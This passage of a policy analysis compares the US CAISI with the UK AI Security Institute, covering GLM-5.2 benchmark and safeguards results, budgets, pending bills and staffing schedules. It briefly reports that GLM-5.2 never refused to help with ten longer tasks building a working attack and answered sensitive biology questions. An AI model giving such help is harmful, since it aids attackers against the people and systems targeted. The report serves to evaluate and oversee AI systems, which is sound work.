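| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
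| School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The last two tests were too easy to separate the models. On the two software tests, GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs, where the tasks are public, and 36 points behind on a private test that CAISI had written. The private test may be harder, but some of the public tasks may also have been in GLM-5.2's training data. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6, an older model. CAISI didn't need a large budget to make this independent check of Z.ai's claim.

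CAISI also combined the results into a single scale with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points better has odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance. For its overall scale, CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the scores of 35 models on 15 sets of tasks, so it can compare models that didn't take exactly the same tests. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That is doubtful for a model that is good at mathematics and bad at hacking, so CAISI fitted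 a separate scale for cyber tasks.

On these scales GLM-5.2 was about level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and level at hacking with Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The UK Institute's comparison that month found a similar gap at hacking, so CAISI reached much the same conclusion on about a ninth of the budget. The agreement is a useful check on both institutes, though not a fully independent one, because CAISI ran its agents with Inspect, British software that the British government paid for and CAISI used for free.

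The computing was probably cheap too. CAISI hasn't said how many processors it used, but 16 of them for a month, at an illustrative $4 an hour each, would cost about $47,000, or half a per cent of its annual budget.

The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI marked those answers for willingness and detail but not for accuracy, which would matter most to somebody planning an attack. Judging accuracy can require classified knowledge, and CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so a public report of this kind could not go much further.

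### A dispute over whether CAISI still publishes

According to Transformer, in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Neither account quite fits what CAISI has released. In July it published its report on GLM-5.2 and its joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK Institute. By mid-November it had also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation.

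But the three models that CAISI assessed publicly in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are all Chinese. American models appear in the GLM-5.2 report only for comparison. CAISI evidently had good access to them, since it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. A rule against publishing assessments of American models would explain both the press reports and the exceptions, though nobody has confirmed that such a rule exists. In late November, NIST's page for CAISI still listed the GLM-5.2 report as the latest news.

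### How much does money explain?

Money very likely explains much of the difference in scale. An institute with perhaps $2.5 million left after salaries could hardly spend months on each new cyber range, as the UK Institute does. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured hacking ability with two public sets of tasks and no range. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to fund the institute better.

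CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, while its public role changed a great deal. In late 2024 it published detailed findings on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but in 2026 it published nothing similar. The same budget now pays for less testing, because models need longer and more expensive tests, but publishing the results of tests CAISI has already run costs very little.

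Political backing is the more obvious explanation for that change. In June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Britain's government has no comparable power over these models. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do, yet Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The British prime minister, by contrast, read the UK Institute's warning aloud to a parliamentary committee, a kind of attention that a larger budget would not have given CAISI.

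The leadership changes had mainly political causes, at least in Burns's case. The UK Institute has also had at least three directors, but Hogarth has been its chair throughout. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. If someone can lose the top job at CAISI for having worked at Anthropic, other candidates from the industry may decide not to apply, whatever the salary.

Pay rules are probably less of an obstacle than they seem. Kratsios said that it is hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed bringing them in for limited "tours of duty". The UK Institute has the same problem. Its highest advertised salary is £145,000 (about $194,000), roughly the top of the general pay scale for American federal employees, yet it has hired over 100 technical staff. Faster hiring, sponsored visas and money for more posts may help recruitment more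 than a higher limit on pay would, although American researchers may expect higher salaries than British ones.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because much of the American government's knowledge of weapons and hacking is in the Energy Department's laboratories, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If they do the classified testing, CAISI's small size doesn't mean the whole government is weak at testing, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK Institute and none found by CAISI. But in 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and what classified teams find might never appear in companies' documents.

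Comparing two countries can't separate the effects of these causes, especially since the causes tend to occur together. A government that values its testers will probably fund them, keep their leaders and take their results seriously. If the move towards the White House brings CAISI more money, as some people hope, its funding and political standing will rise together, and even a clear improvement in its work won't show which was responsible.

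## What a US testbed bill would have to fund and how long it would take

Several bills before Congress would give CAISI a basis in law, more money or a testbed. Any that are not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Members can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it has to go through committee again. The current texts still matter because members often reuse them. For example, the Senate's most detailed plan for a testbed revises a bill that lapsed almost two years ago.

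### Which bills would create a testbed

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* would require NIST to run a pilot programme that uses testbeds to develop ways of measuring AI systems. NIST would have two years to build the testbeds and demonstrate standards, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *TEST AI Act of 2025*. The main users would be federal agencies that want to know whether an AI system is reliable. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act*, lists no action since the bill's introduction on 7 May 2025.

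The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) goes further and would establish CAISI in law and order NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint testbed programme. Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced it with two other senators on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024. The new version went to the same committee.

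House members have argued mostly about money. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill of nearly 270 pages. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027 to 2029 and create a testbed programme. But it would also stop states from regulating frontier model development, a restriction many state politicians oppose.

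Three weeks later the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a narrower bill by Obernolte, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). As drafted on 16 June, it would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI and has no testbed programme. Obernolte called the sum “insufficient”, Roll Call reported. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the proposed increases might be too small.

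In November, Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress starts that would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with him, and may go ahead without his support.

Two more bills would put the testing outside the Commerce Department. A Senate bill of September 2025 would have the Energy Department run it. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists that bill as introduced, with no later action. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. For now, the government has only an executive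 order of 2 June, under which developers can choose to provide up to 30 days' access.

The Future of AI Innovation Act (the Senate bill) is the best bill to compare with how the UK built its institute. It has detailed provisions on classified testing, the national laboratories and developers' models, and its text is stable, unlike that of the FRONTIER Act. It also has a fair chance of being reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. But Trump will still be president, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

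### What the Senate bill would set up

NIST would have 90 days from enactment to establish the centre. Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would have to start the testbed programme, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. The programme would bring together NIST, companies and the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Their staff would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear matters, using classified testbeds at the laboratories if necessary. Developers could offer their foundation models for testing but wouldn't have to.

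The part of the bill that creates the centre and the testbed doesn't specify an amount of funding, and there doesn't seem to be an official cost estimate. The closest is the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), which covers a similar centre with an authorisation of $10 million. That bill had a much narrower purpose, so its estimate is little help in pricing a testbed.

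The bill is clearer about who pays the laboratories. NIST must reimburse them for the computers, testbeds or experts they provide to it. "The Secretary" may waive this rule if doing so helps the Commerce Department's missions, but the clause doesn't specify which secretary. The reference to Commerce suggests the Commerce Secretary, who could then excuse NIST from reimbursing another department. But a separate clause prevents the bill from giving Commerce the use of the Energy Department's money. Congress would need to settle this before anyone could plan a budget that assumes free laboratory time.

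The confidentiality rules have a similar problem. A participating company decides which of its material is confidential, and only the company and NIST may see that material. The rules don't give the Energy Department access, although its laboratories would do the classified tests. This is probably an oversight, and companies could consent to wider access, but a cautious company lawyer might use the clause to withhold a model from the people best qualified to test it.

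### The British build, line by line

The table compares the main things that Britain built or bought with what the Senate bill provides.

| What Britain has | Provision in the Senate bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 technical staff | a centre, with no staff number | permitted without money |
| Operations staff | no specific provision | absent |
| Extra pay for technical staff | longer authority to hire technical experts | permitted without money |
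| Queries to closed models | developers may volunteer their models | permitted without money |
| Processors | use of the laboratories' computers, normally for payment | permitted without money |
| Secure environments | classified testbeds at the laboratories | permitted without money |
| Contractors | use of companies' facilities and expertise | permitted without money |
| Research grants | none for safety research in the testbed provisions | absent |

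No line counts as funded, and even the $100 million in the House draft would only be an authorisation.

Operations staff are easy to overlook because NIST can hire administrators without a special law, but Britain's Taskforce treated its civil servants as being as important as its researchers. If NIST has to run a testbed with its existing contract and personnel offices, new researchers may wait a long time for computers, badges and clearances. The House bill handles this better by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint whatever officers and employees the centre needs.

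NIST's authority to hire some experts outside the normal process may expire just as a testbed starts to recruit. CBO described it in 2024 as lasting until 2027, unless Congress has extended it since. The Senate bill would extend it through 2035, according to the summary at Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives bill would instead let the centre pay up to 15 people as much as the Vice President's salary, roughly $290,000. In a team of 100, the other 85 would be limited to what other pay rules allow. Obernolte also proposed removing the cap of 15, and withdrew that amendment too. The UK Institute offers its technical allowance at every level of its published pay scale.

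The nearest American equivalent to the British arrangement for processors is the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers for researchers and students. The House Science Committee approved a bill for it on the same day as the CAISI bill, and the Senate bill makes it a partner in the testbed programme. But a testbed would have to compete with universities for time on the computers unless Congress gave the testers the kind of priority that the UK Institute has.

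The Senate bill includes prize competitions but no equivalent of the British grants. Competitors must find the money to work on a problem before they can win a prize for solving it, which suits companies better than it suits a university group that needs to pay a doctoral student for three years.

### What 100 technical staff would cost

The example below covers a full year at a US body with as many technical staff as the UK Institute, after it has finished recruiting. It converts British figures at $1.34 to the pound.

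| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 × $350,000 = $35.0m | 100 × $450,000 = $45.0m |
| Operations and policy staff | 10 × $250,000 = $2.5m | 30 × $250,000 = $7.5m |
| Model queries | 20 models × 500 attempts × $100 = $1.0m | 40 models × 1,000 attempts × $200 = $8.0m |
| Processors, all year at $4 an hour | 160 = $5.6m | 480 = $16.8m |
| Secure environments | $3.0m | $12.0m |
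| Contractors | 10 contracts × $400,000 = $4.0m | 25 contracts × $400,000 = $10.0m |
| Research grants | $5.0m | $20.0m |
| Total | $56.1m | $119.3m |

The low staff cost comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of an expanded CAISI. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. The high case uses the same multiplier with a salary of $250,000. Operations and policy staff earn about $140,000 in both cases. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. The low case uses one for every ten, and the high case adds people to brief officials and deal with companies.

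Model queries are priced per attempt. A typical attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest British cyber range, cost $168 with one model and $429 with another, but most tests are shorter. Developers may also provide free access. The 160 processors in the low case are enough to fine-tune one trillion-parameter model or run ten copies of it. The high case allows for three such jobs at once.

A contract price of $400,000 is close to what the Institute paid in 2024 for a few months of cyber testing and advice. There are two grant figures because it is unclear how many years the Institute's £15 million covers. It comes to about $20 million a year if it covers one year and $5 million a year if it covers four. The sums for secure environments are guesses, because neither the bills nor the British accounts give a price. This money would have to cover classified computers, monitoring and the machines that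 run cyber ranges.

The totals come to $561,000 and $1.19 million per technical employee. Britain's £60 million a year (about $80 million) falls between them, at most $804,000 per technical employee.

IFP's own method gives a total near the low case. With 110 to 117 staff at $350,000 each, plus 10 per cent for other overheads, its base is $42 million to $45 million. Adding 10 per cent of that for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing produces $50 million to $53 million. (IFP's headline estimate for a fully equipped CAISI is $84 million, but that is for a larger body. Its four areas of work would cost $52 million before support staff and computing, enough for about 149 people.)

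Two of IFP's assumptions look too optimistic given the British experience. IFP allots 8 per cent of the budget to computing, or about $3.4 million for a body of this size. That would rent fewer than 100 processors for a year, with nothing left for queries. IFP also expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. But Zero Energy was too easy for the best models from the start, so a budget should assume that engineers will have to keep building new tests, at least for cyber.

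### How far the proposed sums would go

At the low-case cost per person, the House bill's $20 million would pay for about 36 technical staff. The President's budget for fiscal 2027 requested $27 million for CAISI, enough for 48. The $100 million in the House draft is almost twice what the low case would require and 84 per cent of what the high case would require.

CAISI may be starting from more than its $10 million appropriation. IFP puts its current budget at $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. This probably explains why Transformer put the UK Institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while other sources put it at eight or nine times. At $561,000 each, $15 million would pay for 27 technical staff, which is close to the 30 or so implied by Transformer's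 comparison of the two workforces. If CAISI has to repay the loan, some of any new funding will go toward repayment.

### What the Energy Department's laboratories could absorb

The national laboratories already have supercomputers, classified rooms and weapons scientists. They could therefore take on two lines of the example budget, processors and secure environments, which together cost $8.6 million in the low case and $28.8 million in the high case. Without those two lines, the testing body would need $47.5 million to $90.5 million. The laboratories' scientists could also replace some contractors.

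These would be savings for NIST rather than for the taxpayer. A laboratory that lends 160 processors to a testbed can't use them for its own research, and under the Senate bill it would normally charge NIST for them. Testers may also have to wait for time on a large machine just when a developer is about to release a model.

The laboratories can't absorb most of the staff costs, which make up 67 per cent of the total in the low case and 44 per cent in the high case. They also can't absorb the cost of querying a closed model on its developer's servers. For classified questions, they would need the developer to install the model on a secure government system and trust the laboratory with its weights. The US government may find this easier to arrange than Britain does, because the companies are American and a weapons laboratory is better protected than a commercial cloud account.

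### A schedule from the British dates

The British dates in the table below run from June 2023, when the Taskforce had only one researcher, though the government had announced £100 million for it two months earlier. The corresponding date for an American testbed is the day it receives its money, which may be long after the President signs the bill.

If the new Congress passes a law like the Senate bill by July 2027, which would be quick, the money could be available in October 2027, when the next federal financial year starts. That would require Congress to pass its spending bills on time, but it usually extends the previous year's funding for a few months instead, normally without letting agencies start new programmes. In the 2026 financial year, NIST's spending plan was still under review at the end of March. April 2028 is therefore a more realistic date for the money.

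The table shows both dates for a new body. The April version also adds an assumed three months to every step for slower federal hiring. The last column shows what would happen if Congress greatly increased CAISI's 2027 appropriation without waiting for a new law. It assumes that CAISI has 30 technical staff now, that its first recruits arrive after three months, and that it then grows by three people a month, as the UK Institute did.

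| Milestone | Britain, from June 2023 | New body, money in October 2027 | New body, money in April 2028, slower hiring | Larger CAISI, money in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new researchers | 11 weeks | December 2027 | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| Testing before release | 8 months | June 2028 | March 2029 | already under way |
| 30 technical staff | 11 months | September 2028 | June 2029 | probably there already |
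| 100 technical staff | 33 months | July 2030 | April 2031 | June 2029 |

Expanding CAISI would save one to two years. It already has agreements with developers, working software and a core of respected researchers, all of which took Britain most of a year to assemble. A new testbed programme could use CAISI's people, and the Senate bill puts both under NIST. The risk is that officials will wait for the new programme's money before they expand CAISI.

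The bill's deadlines fit this schedule badly. If it became law in July 2027, the agencies would have to start the programme by July 2028, perhaps three months after the money arrived and before the first recruits started. An evaluation of its success would be due by July 2031, only three months after the programme reached 100 technical staff. The programme would end in July 2034 unless Congress renewed it, so a researcher who joined in 2031 would have three years in the job, and later recruits would have less.

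Security clearances would add more time. If a clearance takes six to twelve months (another assumption), someone who started in September 2028 could first work on classified material between March and September 2029. The laboratories have cleared staff who could begin earlier, which is a good reason to involve them. Federal agencies also have to fill most posts with American citizens, and usually only citizens can get a clearance. Many researchers in California come from abroad, and an American body couldn't recruit them as freely as the UK Institute can, so hiring three people a month may be too optimistic.

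A new body could not spend a full budget in its first year either. If its team grew from nothing to 30 over 11 months, it would average about 15 technical staff, costing $8 million or $9 million at the low-case rate. CBO expects a similar delay under an AI education bill that the House Science Committee approved in June. The bill would authorise $1,055 million a year, but CBO estimates that the National Science Foundation would spend $42 million in the first year and $359 million in the second. Those programmes include scholarships and fellowships, which pay out slowly, so a testbed would probably spend its money faster. Still, an appropriation that stays available for several years would be more useful than a large sum that expires after one.

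The administration could start sooner with money it already has. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 per cent of it. The Commerce Department could also buy equipment from its fund for one-off costs. Other agencies could lend staff to CAISI or pay it for evaluations, but IFP thinks these smaller measures would not be enough even for a limited version of the centre, which it estimates would cost $26 million a year. The House's proposed cut to NIST's research budget would make this harder, because any money for CAISI would come from laboratories already losing funds.

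### Objections to using Britain as a model

Much of Britain's early speed came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's backing. He released an experienced official to run the Taskforce, his data team found it computers, and his summit gave it a deadline. Congress can't legislate this kind of backing. The White House removed a CAISI director after four days, and the administration reportedly stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

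The objection is largely right about the first year but weaker for later years. The UK Institute added about 70 of its 100 technical staff between May 2024 and March 2026, mostly after Sunak had left office. By then it had a budget, a recruitment process and a reputation, and a statute can at least help with the first two. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

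However, that bill would not have prevented the events of 2026. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and would not have to publish evaluations. Congress could add a fixed term and a duty to publish at least a summary. White House support would still matter, and it is qualified. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee in early 2026 that putting CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's plans. But MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, which is different from building a large testing team.

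The Institute was still recruiting on the same salary scale in September 2026, which suggests that British pay is still a useful guide even though AI companies have grown much richer since 2023. An American body would recruit closer to the companies' headquarters and might have to offer more. If it paid each of its 100 technical staff an extra $100,000, plus 30 per cent for benefits, it would spend another $13 million a year, raising the low case by 23 per cent to about $69 million. An authorisation of $100 million would cover that, but one of $20 million wouldn't cover even the original salaries. The legal limit on how many people can receive higher pay is a bigger obstacle than the money, and removing it would add no cost until the body hired someone at that pay.

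A cheaper option would be to let Britain do the testing and share the results. The two institutes already have an agreement to exchange research, the British software is free, and the House bill would expressly allow CAISI to work with similar bodies abroad. This makes sense for some kinds of work. An American team has little reason to write its own version of Inspect, for example.

But Britain can test American models only if the companies, and in practice the US government, allow it. If the US had relied on British results when that access broke down in September 2026, it would have cut off its own source of information. CAISI also has tasks that Britain might not prioritize, such as looking for backdoors in Chinese models. A second set of tests is also a useful check, as the differing cyber results in the 2024 joint test showed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer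 that, since these are American companies, the US should be able to do what the UK Institute does.

The two governments could still split the expensive work of building cyber ranges by taking turns, while each ran its own tests on new models. If a hard range takes five months to build and lasts for only one generation of models, each country would save several months of its best engineers' time whenever the other built one.
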